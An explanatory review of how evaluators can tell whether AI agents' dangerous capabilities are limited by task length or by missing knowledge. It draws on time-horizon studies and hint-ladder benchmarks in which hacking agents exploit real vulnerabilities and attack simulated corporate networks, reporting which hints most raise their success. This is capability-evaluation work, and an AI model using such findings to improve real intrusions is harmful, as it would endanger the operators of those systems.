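# Methods for telling horizon-gated from knowledge-gated AI hazards

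## What it means for length or knowledge to hold back a hazard

A hazard is horizon-gated when an AI system cannot yet cause the harm because it cannot sustain a long enough chain of dependent steps, and knowledge-gated when the system lacks a fact, technique or insight that some step requires. Safety tests usually measure how often a system completes a dangerous task. A score of zero could result from either limit, so finding the cause requires further experiments.

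Suppose two AI systems attack the same simulated company network and both fail. The first probes machine after machine but never finds the weakness that would let it in. The second finds the weakness early, breaks in and collects several sets of login credentials, but many steps later it loses track of which credentials open which machine and repeats wrong guesses until the run ends. A one-line hint about the weakness might be all the first system needed, but it wouldn't help the second, which found the weakness on its own.

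Both are attempting a hazardous task, meaning one whose completion outside a test would do serious harm. Both are also agents, which are models that act through tools in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The scaffold is the software that runs the loop, the tools and the memory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a harness and counts it as half of the agent. A test therefore measures the model together with its scaffold.

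A cyber range is a simulated network on which an AI agent can safely attempt a multi-stage attack. Results from two ranges run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, show that the number of steps in an attack does not by itself explain whether a model succeeds. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, but a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in only 3 of 10. If the number of steps alone decided the outcome, a model that usually completes 32 steps should hardly ever fail at 7. However, the steps may differ greatly in size, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the model failed the shorter attack because it lacked knowledge.

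### Testing for a binding constraint

A constraint on length or knowledge binds if relieving it, with all else unchanged, raises the agent's success rate. Let *p* be the agent's success rate before any change, *k* its rate after an experimenter supplies the missing knowledge, and *h* its rate after the experimenter instead relieves the limit on length, for example by starting the agent from a correct halfway point. Knowledge binds if *k* is greater than *p*, and length binds if *h* is greater than *p*.

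On this definition, gating depends on both the task and the agent, including the agent's scaffold. A scaffold that wrote every credential to a file might fix the forgetful agent's problem without any change to its model. The effect of scaffolds varies in practice. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, ran the same tasks on two general-purpose testing systems and found that two of five models scored significantly higher on one of them. On a larger set of tasks the gap nearly vanished, with OpenAI's o3 managing tasks of 116 minutes on one system and 119 minutes on the other. These results give some reassurance about swapping one ordinary scaffold for another, but they offer little evidence about a scaffold built to compensate for a particular weakness.

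"Horizon-gated" and "knowledge-gated" are not standard terms. Papers on hacking agents distinguish a zero-day setting, where the agent must find an undisclosed flaw, from a one-day setting, where the flaw is already public and the agent typically receives a description of it. Work on agents more broadly separates planning (deciding what the steps are) from execution (carrying out known steps). Studies of biological risk tend to measure uplift, which is how much more successful a person or group is with AI help than without it. Comparing one-day with zero-day results comes close to a test for knowledge gating. The planning-execution distinction and uplift fit less well, since a plan contains knowledge and an AI helper can supply both knowledge and sustained work.

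### What an agent can fail to know

"Knowledge" includes both facts about the target and general technique, which an experimenter would supply in quite different ways. Facts about the target, such as which version of a program a server runs or which employee's account can reach the backups, apply only to that target and usually take just a sentence to convey. General technique is knowledge of how a whole class of weakness works and what an attacker can do with it. It applies to many targets and fills textbooks.

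Another kind of knowledge is the insight that connects the facts and the technique. An agent might correctly list two minor flaws and understand each one, yet not see that together they open a path to the machine it is trying to reach. This kind of knowledge is hard to test because stating the insight gives the agent part of the plan, but without it the agent may fail even when it has every fact and technique it needs. A report that an agent failed despite being given the information is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which information the agent received.

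The forgetful agent raises a further difficulty because it had its credentials and lost them. It would probably succeed if it were given them again at the right moment, so by the test above it looks knowledge-gated. The sensible rule is to count a fact as missing knowledge only if the agent never had it. If the agent found the fact and then lost it, the failure is one of sustaining the chain. In an experiment, this means supplying facts at the start of a run and recording what the agent discovers for itself.

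### Three meanings of "horizon"

The required horizon of a task is the fewest effective steps a competent solver would need to finish it. The realised horizon is the number of steps an agent took in a given run, including detours and repeated errors. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If an agent lacks one fact at step six and spends the next sixty steps guessing, someone who sees only the eighty-step log could wrongly conclude that the task was too long for the agent.

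In an extreme case they describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. It sent the question to the wrong person, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run contains 98 agent actions, but the task can hardly have needed more than about two dozen.

There is also no single natural unit for measuring length. Wang and colleagues list tool calls, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), clock time and changes to the outside world as possible measures, and a run can be long on one and short on another. They call a task long-horizon when success depends on the agent keeping track of the current state, respecting how later steps rest on earlier ones, or repairing its mistakes over many rounds of action. The dependence between steps is what matters here. METR's *Task-Completion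 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work.

The time horizon is a different quantity again, and the one that newspapers quote. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and then set agents the same work. For each agent METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises:

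chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

Here *a* reflects how capable the agent is and *b* how steeply its success falls as *t* grows. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *a* equals *b* log *t*. It measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In March 2026, Cotra put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR and does not take the number literally. Two months later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Faster Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported the new model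 at roughly that limit. Twelve hours is the safer figure to work with, though it is also imprecise.

The task set is weakest at its long end. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version, METR classed 31 as taking a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

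Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's notes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures were random slips along a chain of a given length, nearly all the tasks should have had mixed results. Consistent failure suggests a cause particular to those tasks, possibly a technique the agent lacks. This evidence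 is not conclusive, because human time mixes length with difficulty, and two tasks that take people equally long may differ greatly in both.

Figures from real work suggest the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Those rates are well below what a 12-hour benchmark horizon might suggest, though the models and the tasks both differ. Success also varied widely by kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. Some of that difference may come from task length, which the breakdown does not hold fixed.

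### Why the cause of failure matters

An agent can gain a missing fact all at once, by searching for it, reading a document that a user pastes in, or getting it from an accomplice. If that fact was the only thing holding back the hazard, the hazard comes within reach in an afternoon, with no new model and no warning in any trend line. Technique and insight are usually harder to hand over, but the evaluator still has to ask who could supply what the agent lacks, and how easily.

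No document can remove a limit on length, but the limit may weaken for many hazards at once as agents improve, because keeping track of a long job is useful in nearly every kind of work. Suppose length alone holds back a hazard that would take a skilled person 96 hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon is three doublings short of a 50% chance of completing it. At 131 days per doubling, METR's estimate for models released since 2023, the gap closes in about 13 months. At 196 days per doubling, the trend since 2019, it closes in about 19. (METR made both estimates before it corrected an error in its method in March 2026.) The agent's starting horizon could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that shifts the result by more than a year even at the faster rate, so neither figure should be treated as a firm date.

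How closely different hazards would move together is an open question. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon for cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Help Net Security reports that two later models beat that trend by a wide margin. But hacking is closely related to other software work, so this trend may not carry over to other hazards. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon in software therefore does not imply a similar horizon in laboratory work.

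### When both constraints bind, or neither does

Both constraints can bind at once. For example, an agent might succeed in 5% of runs unaided, 20% with a hint, 15% when started halfway through the task, and 70% with both forms of help. Length and knowledge each hold this agent back, and most of the gain comes only when both constraints are relieved together.

The definition can give the wrong answer when the success rate starts at zero, as it often does with the most serious hazards. Suppose an agent can't find the weakness and would lose its credentials later in the attack even if it did. Giving it only a hint about the weakness, or only help with memory, leaves its success rate at zero because the other problem still stops it. Testing one constraint at a time would therefore suggest that neither binds, even though both prevent success. The experimenter has to relieve both together, or give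 credit for partial progress so that improvements short of full success show up in the results.

Something other than length or knowledge may be the obstacle. An agent may lack a tool or access. AISI's cyber ranges begin after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network, so a high score there doesn't show whether the agent could have gained that foothold itself. An agent may also run out of budget. AISI capped each task in its narrower cyber suite at 2.5 million tokens, and an agent that hits such a cap can appear to have lost track of the task.

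Skill is the hardest of these to tell apart from knowledge. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. It is hard to name a fact that would have made those designs useful, and they lacked something closer to judgement. In a laboratory, the missing skill may be a person's manual skill. A model may also refuse the task, and experimenters will record that as an ordinary failure unless they check for refusals.

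## How the two constraints predict different experimental results

A single formula can represent both constraints. Suppose a task has *m* steps that each require knowledge the agent may lack, and *n* routine steps that it knows how to carry out. The agent passes each knowledge step with probability *q* and each routine step with probability *p*. If any failure ends the attempt, and success at one step doesn't change the odds at another, the chance *P* of completing the task is

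P = q^m × p^n

If *q* is zero, the agent never gets past a knowledge step without help. If *q* is between zero and one, the agent sometimes guesses the missing fact or works it out.

The closest published precedent is *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), in which Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues analyze errors in text written by language models. They separate a few key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, from the many tokens that nearby text makes easy to predict. Each group has its own error rate, which gives a formula of the same shape. They argue that long outputs fail at a few decisive points, and that a missing fact tends to produce the same error in every attempt, while slips vary between attempts. But they model errors per token, not per task step, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the formula's quantities together on one benchmark.

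An evaluator who observes only *P* has one equation with four unknowns. For example, an agent might complete each of three tasks about 10% of the time, with *p* at 0.99 throughout. Task A has 230 routine steps and requires nothing the agent doesn't know. Task B has 6 routine steps and one step that depends on a fact the agent lacks, which it gets past with probability *q* = 0.106. Task C has 115 routine steps and one knowledge step with *q* = 0.316. The evaluator can give the agent the missing fact, which raises *q* to 1, halve the number of routine steps, or do both.

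| Task | Unaided | Fact supplied | Routine steps halved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, no missing fact | 10% | 10% (×1.0) | 31% (×3.2) | 31% (×3.2) |
| B: short, missing fact | 10% | 94% (×9.4) | 10% (×1.0) | 97% (×9.7) |
| C: fairly long, missing fact | 10% | 31% (×3.2) | 18% (×1.8) | 56% (×5.7) |

Supplying the fact has no effect on A but nearly solves B. Halving the length of A triples its success rate, while halving B makes almost no difference because the six easy steps weren't causing the failures. Both changes help with C, so length and knowledge both limit success on it.

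Percentage points give a confusing picture of task C. The fact adds about 21 points when the task is long and 38 when it is short, which makes it look more important in the short version. In both versions it multiplies the success rate by 3.2. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

log P = m log q + n log p

Each change therefore adds a fixed amount on a log scale, whatever the agent's starting rate. Percentage points still matter for judging danger, since a rise from 30% to 90% is far more alarming than one from 1% to 3%, although both triple the rate. An experimenter should report gains both on a log scale and in percentage points.

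In task C, missing knowledge and task length each account for half of the shortfall on the log scale. Knowledge appears to matter more in the table because supplying the fact removes all of the knowledge half, whereas halving the steps removes only part of the length half. Any comparison of a hint with shortening therefore has to account for how much of each problem the experimenter removed.

If the experimenter runs a task at several lengths and plots log *P* against *n*, the formula predicts a straight line with a slope of log *p*. Extending the line back to zero steps gives *m* log *q*, the effect of the missing knowledge alone. For task C, the success rates at two lengths are enough to recover a *p* of 0.99 and a combined knowledge term of 0.316, but not to separate *m* from *q*. For example, one step with a 10.6% chance of success gives the same overall success rate as two steps with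 a 32.6% chance each.

### The horizon formula

When an agent has all the knowledge it needs, *P* is simply *p*^n. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for the number of steps gives the horizon *H*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show how small gains in step accuracy compound. At a *p* of 0.99, the 50% horizon is about 69 steps. At 0.999 it is about 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the horizon about ten times longer. They offer the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

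A knowledge gap shortens the horizon that an evaluator would measure:

H = (ln(s) − m ln(q)) / ln(p)

Suppose the evaluator varies the length of task C to find the length at which the agent succeeds 20% of the time. That length is about 45 steps, compared with 160 for an agent that has the fact. Someone who saw only the 45-step result might blame poor endurance, though the two agents are equally reliable at routine work. At a 50% threshold, the agent without the fact has no horizon, because it passes the knowledge step only 31.6% of the time and so can't reach 50% at any task length.

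### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work that the task would take a person. Statisticians call this chance a hazard rate, but "failure rate" avoids confusion with the harms an AI might cause. If the rate is constant, success falls exponentially with task length *t*:

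chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

Here *T* is the 50% horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

On the half-life model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons across AI models, while a half-life implies about three times. Agents fail more often on fairly short tasks than the half-life model predicts. We'd expect this if some of those tasks required knowledge the agents lacked,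 although other differences in difficulty would have the same effect.

Nine months later, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

chance of success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The parameter λ sets the time scale, and *k* determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if it is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord warned that horizons at high success rates remain deeply uncertain. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the two fit the data about equally well.

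However, the failure rate can appear to fall in the data even if it never falls within any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate would be 72% on ten-minute tasks, 29% on 80-minute tasks and 27% on 90-minute tasks. Success drops by 28% over the first ten minutes, but by only about 7% of its value between 80 and 90 minutes, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

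Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve that seems to indicate a falling failure rate can also come from a constant or rising one if the tasks vary enough in difficulty. Running each task twice can help distinguish these cases. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that both runs succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at twice the length, however much the tasks vary. The matching length is less than double if the failure rate rises and more than double if it falls.

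Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. In METR's older data release, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, this finding was less secure and disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had measured human times. The test also assumes that a 30-minute task is like the first 30 minutes of a longer one, which METR's data can't confirm. The apparent rise may just mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time. Zhao points out that settling the question requires the same task at several lengths.

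Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, directly varied the length of artificial tasks. A curve with a constant failure rate fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This gives some support to the simple formula, but Mittal didn't compare the constant rate with a gradually rising one.

### Recovery and changing error rates

Real agents sometimes repair their mistakes. If an agent with a *p* of 0.99 repairs half its slips before they do any damage, its effective reliability is 0.995, and its success rate on task A rises from 10% to 32%. Halving the task's length has almost exactly the same effect. A scaffold that catches errors should therefore help with A and do little for B. Experimenters can use this difference as another way to look for a limit on length.

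How often agents recover from mistakes depends on the setting and on how they choose their actions. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Software agents often missed their own errors but recovered anyway because their environment gave them rich feedback. Agents operating computers noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck. In experiments reported in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that picked one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that looked ahead at the consequences of their options recovered consistently.

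Errors also cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong, so estimating *p* from the overall share of wrong steps is risky. Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are wrong, but its errors come in bursts of five. A burst then begins only about once in 500 steps, and the agent has a 63% chance of getting through 230 steps without one, whereas the simple formula would predict 10%. For a task that a single error ruins, *p* has to be the chance of avoiding a first error at each step.

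The failure rate may also change as a run goes on, and both Sinha and colleagues and Mittal measured step accuracy falling within runs. This affects how much improvement an experimenter should expect from a shorter task. Take a task with a 10% success rate and cut it in half:

- If the failure rate is constant, success rises to 32%.
- If it falls along the way, with *k* at 0.6 as in Ord's later account, success rises to only 22%.
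- If it climbs in proportion to the distance covered, success rises to 56%.

A modest gain from halving is therefore weak evidence against a limit on length.

A problem's total length can affect even its first few steps. *seqBench* (2025) showed that models were much more likely to go wrong at an early step, such as the fifth, when the problem required 80 steps than when it required 20. Shortening such a problem also makes the remaining steps more reliable, so it should help more than the formula predicts.

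According to *LEAD* (2026), errors in long reasoning problems concentrate on a few hard steps, so the effect of halving a task depends on which half the experimenter removes. If that half contains a step the agent doesn't know how to do, success may rise sharply because the experimenter has removed a knowledge constraint, even though the shorter length appears to be the cause.

Even the routine steps can draw on abilities that respond differently to task length. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports tests in which models had to recognise records they had already seen, process new ones and keep a running count. Models made more errors in recognising old records as runs got longer, but processing stayed roughly stable and they made no counting errors. A single value of *p* would average these abilities together, and a shorter task would mainly help agents that rely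 on recalling things from far back.

### When a missing fact makes the task longer

The formula treats a missing fact as a single gamble, but an agent can often find the fact by taking extra steps to search for it. Suppose task D takes 30 routine steps for an agent that knows which machine on a network holds a certain file. An agent without that fact must first search for 200 steps. If it completes each of the 230 steps with probability 0.99, it succeeds in about 10% of runs.

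Task D now looks just like task A. Both take 230 steps, both have a 10% success rate, and in both the agent fails by making a mistake at some step. The record contains no step where the agent stops for lack of knowledge. But if the experimenter tells the agent which machine to use, its success rate on task D rises to 74%.

D and A differ in the required horizon, which is 30 steps for D and 230 for A. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) likewise measured task length by the number of actions in a reference solution rather than by what each model did. Success declined as length increased in 45 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six kinds of task. The longer tasks may have been harder in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that length caused the failures.

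Missing knowledge also lengthens tasks for people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, outside contractors, who had to learn the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's own maintainers to resolve the same issues. When an evaluator measures a task's length by contractors' times, some of that length is time spent acquiring knowledge. An agent may therefore fail an "eight-hour" task more because it lacks context than because it can't sustain long work.

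Better endurance would also help with task D. Raising *p* to 0.995 lifts the unaided success rate from 10% to 32%, because the agent is more likely to finish its long search. Both length and knowledge therefore limit success on this task, even though most of the length comes from one missing fact.

### The two-by-two experiment

To examine both constraints together, an experimenter can run a long and a short version of a task, each with and without the missing fact. The short version must still require the fact, and supplying the fact mustn't give away other parts of the solution. The experimenter then works out how many times higher the success rate is with the fact than without it, and compares the short version with the long one:

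R = (short with fact / short without fact) / (long with fact / long without fact)

If *R* is 1, the fact multiplies success by the same factor at both lengths, as the simple formula predicts. Any other value indicates an interaction, meaning that the effect of the fact depends on the length of the task.

| Task and how the experimenter shortens it | Long, no fact | Long, with fact | Short, no fact | Short, with fact | R |
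|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: half the routine steps | 10% | 31% | 18% | 56% | 1.0 |
| D: half the routine steps, same search | 10% | 74% | 12% | 86% | 1.0 |
| D: half the routine steps, half the search | 10% | 74% | 31% | 86% | 0.37 |

An *R* below 1 means that the fact helps less in the short version. This happens with task D if the experimenter also shrinks the network, so that an agent without the fact searches for only 100 steps. The fact and the smaller network both reduce searching, so their benefits overlap. Such a result suggests that ignorance was holding the agent back by making the task longer. If the experimenter does not shorten the search, *R* stays at 1, but the fact still helps far more than shortening the rest of the task, which makes the knowledge gap clear.

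An *R* above 1 means the fact helps more in the short version. In the long version, the agent may lose track of the fact, or it may no longer be able to use it by the time it matters. If the agent has lost track of the fact, supplying it again just before the agent needs it should bring *R* back towards 1.

Raw percentages can make a very weak interaction look strong. The agent in the earlier example succeeded in 5% of runs unaided, 20% with a hint, 15% from a halfway start and 70% with both. The two changes add 15 and 10 points separately but 65 together. However, the hint multiplies success by 4 and the halfway start multiplies it by 3, so the simple formula predicts 60% for both together. *R* is only about 1.2, and an experimenter would need a great many runs to distinguish that from 1.

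The experiment also needs a control for the extra text. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a block of irrelevant content before every step made the models' running count fail in every trial. A single fact at the start of a run is much less disruptive, but a long technical document might distract an agent enough to hide some of the benefit of the knowledge in it. Giving the other group a document of the same length, without the missing fact, would keep the distraction equal for both groups.

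## Giving the agent missing facts

The most direct way to find out whether an agent lacks a fact is to supply the fact and run the task again. An information ladder does this in stages. The agent attempts the same task under several conditions, called rungs, and each rung adds information to the one below.

The experimenter varies how much information the agent gets as hints and keeps everything else the same. Every run starts from an identical copy of the target, with the same model, scaffold and tools, the same limit on steps and time, and the same rule for what counts as success. For a flaw in a website, the first level of hint might be only the site's address. The second could add the page that contains the flaw, the third the kind of flaw, and the last the full report by the person who discovered it. The agent makes several attempts at each level, and the experimenter looks for the level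 at which the success rate jumps.

If success jumps when the experimenter names the page, not knowing the page was holding the agent back. If success stays flat however many hints the agent gets, the agent either lacks something the hints left out or is failing for a reason that information can't fix. The published hint ladders show exceptions to both readings.

### With and without a description of the flaw

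The simplest ladder has two rungs, one where the agent gets no description of the flaw (zero-day) and one where it does (one-day). The description is usually the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Most of these experiments use published flaws for both rungs and simulate zero-day by withholding the description, so the experimenter has to check that the description wasn't in the model's training data.

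Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, using GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They collected 15 real flaws and gave the agent five attempts at each. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 at least once (87%) when given a description of the flaw, and one (7%) without it. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those with the description, so memorised attacks can't explain the high score.

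This looks like a knowledge gate, and a weak one, since anyone can look up the catalogue entry. But without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those five, so the descriptions must have supplied more than the identity of the flaw. They may have contained details that the attack required, or just kept the agent from spending its run on other ideas. Fang and colleagues saw the agent list several kinds of attack, choose one and never go back to the rest.

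The agent took 24.3 actions on average with the description and 21.3 without it, although one would expect the runs without it to be longer because the agent had to search. Fang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's limited context window was partly responsible. These figures are realised horizons, so they don't show how many steps a successful search would have required.

The gap was narrower in the next comparison. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, tested three agents built on GPT-4o against 40 critical flaws in web applications, with five attempts at each. The best zero-day score was 13% and the best one-day score was 25%. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as a one-day result, but its results section and conclusion give it as the zero-day one.)

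One of the three agents, a general-purpose agent called AutoGPT, did better without the description than with it. Since no agent exceeded 13% without a description, AutoGPT must have scored below 13% with one, and a different agent must have scored the 25%. The rise from 13% to 25% may therefore not be any single agent's improvement.

Zhu and colleagues found in the logs that AutoGPT, when given no description, sometimes came across an easier flaw than the one in the catalogue. Exploiting it could still count as a success, because their scoring accepted any of eight kinds of damage, such as reading protected files or logging in as the administrator, whichever flaw the agent used. This explains the scores without assuming that a true description distracted the agent. Without the description, the agent could break in by any route, while the description pointed it towards a particular, harder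 one. These are different tasks, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much the description helped.

Their worked example is a payroll system that AutoGPT entered through the login form instead of the page with the catalogued flaw. They label that run one-day, meaning the agent had been given a description of the flaw, so it is an odd illustration of why agents did better without a description. It does show that an agent given a hint can succeed without the hint's help.

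### Scoring one flaw at a time

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a stricter scoring rule. The agent must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired version, which ties success to one flaw. The benchmark contains 1,507 flaws and has four levels of information. Level 0 provides the program's source code, and level 1 adds a short description of the flaw. Level 2 adds a crash record that names the functions and lines involved, and level 3 adds the repair itself.

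GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and about 9% at level 1, where the median description is 24 words long. A typical description gives the flaw's approximate location, type and cause together, so the gain at level 1 can't be attributed to any one of them. Giving GPT-4.1 the crash record and the repair raised its success considerably further.

Strict scoring also understates performance at level 0, because the agent cannot know which flaw counts. Across the whole study, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the repaired programs too, usually because they had hit some other flaw, and these earned nothing. Giving credit for any flaw, however, overstates performance at level 0. Wang, Shi and colleagues also checked for memorised answers, and none of four models did significantly better on flaws published before its training data ended.

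Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, divided the information more finely. They used 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and four rungs: no information, the general class of weakness, the class plus the title of the original report, and the full report. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task. Success rates at the bottom and top were:

| Agent | No information | Full report |
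|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Custom agent, o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |

Together, the eight agents succeeded on 4% of tasks on the lowest rung and 47% on the highest. Many of them tied on the two lower rungs, and their scores differed only on the higher ones. The best agent on the lowest rung, Codex CLI with o3-high, came fourth on the highest, so finding flaws and exploiting them seem to require somewhat different abilities. It also refused 14.1% of the time on safety grounds, which may have reduced its success rate.

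Telling the agents only the class of weakness roughly doubled the value of what they found, from $9,700 to $18,705 in total rewards across all eight agents. Individual rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485, so a few high-reward flaws could account for much of the increase. Zhang and colleagues point out that fewer than 1,000 classes exist, and an attacker with no inside knowledge could run the agent once for each.

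The top rung differed from the bottom in more than the information given. On the bottom rung, the agent could exploit any known flaw in that version of the software. On the top rung, it had to exploit a particular flaw, but it also received a program for checking its success and any details the attack required, such as the identifier of a record it had to delete. Some of the rise from 4% to 47% may be due to that extra help.

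### Pages, maps and known weaknesses

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built ladders for two parts of an attack and ran six recent agents on every rung. The web tasks cover 110 flaws in 15 real applications, which the agent attacks from outside without seeing the source code. In the post-exploitation tasks, which cover what an attacker does after breaking in, the agent starts at the edge of a simulated company network and tries to take over as many machines as it can. The eight networks contain 156 machines, of which 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack.

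| Level | Web tasks | Post-exploitation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Address of the application | Address of the entry point |
| 1 | Adds which pages contain flaws | Adds a map of the internal network |
| 2 | Adds the type of flaw on each page | Adds known flaws and other weaknesses, such as the location of leaked credentials |

Agents had 150 steps for each web application and 500 for each network, with a two-hour limit on both. These are the average success rates over three attempts, with the scaffold in brackets:

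| Agent | Web 0 | Web 1 | Web 2 | Post 0 | Post 1 | Post 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 16% | 32% | 33% | 32% | 33% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 15% | 21% | 24% | 15% | 11% | 30% |
| GLM-5.1 (Claude Code) | 8% | 15% | 15% | 11% | 11% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Claude Code) | 8% | 15% | 21% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max (Qwen Code) | 12% | 22% | 20% | 13% | 13% | 18% |
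| Kimi-2.6 (Kimi Code) | 3% | 12% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest at every level. Its web score rose from 16.1% to 33.0%, with nearly all of the gain at level 1, where it reached 32.1%. Its post-exploitation score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%, but almost none of that gain came from the map, since the model scored only 32.5% at level 1.

The other five agents mostly followed the same pattern. Knowing the pages helped all five on the web tasks. When they knew the type of flaw, two scored higher, one scored the same, and two scored slightly lower. In the networks, the six-agent average fell from 15% to 14% with the map, then rose to 23% with the list of weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest increase, though Liu and colleagues left out 12 of its runs because the model refused to continue.

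Differences of a point or two mean little here, because the same agent often finds different flaws on each attempt. If a flaw counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeds, GPT-5.5's web score fell from 47% to 44% when it was also given the flaw types.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the web failures to poor exploration. Agents stayed on the obvious pages and missed those that a user reaches only by working through the application. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six interactions away.

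In the networks, agents wasted many steps on machines with nothing to exploit and made poor use of what they gained. In one network, the intended route went through a company wiki that held credentials for the firm's code repository. The agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it thoroughly, so they never reached the machines beyond. A hint about the credentials would have made this failure look like missing knowledge. In a sense it was, but the agents already had access to the credentials and didn't look for them.

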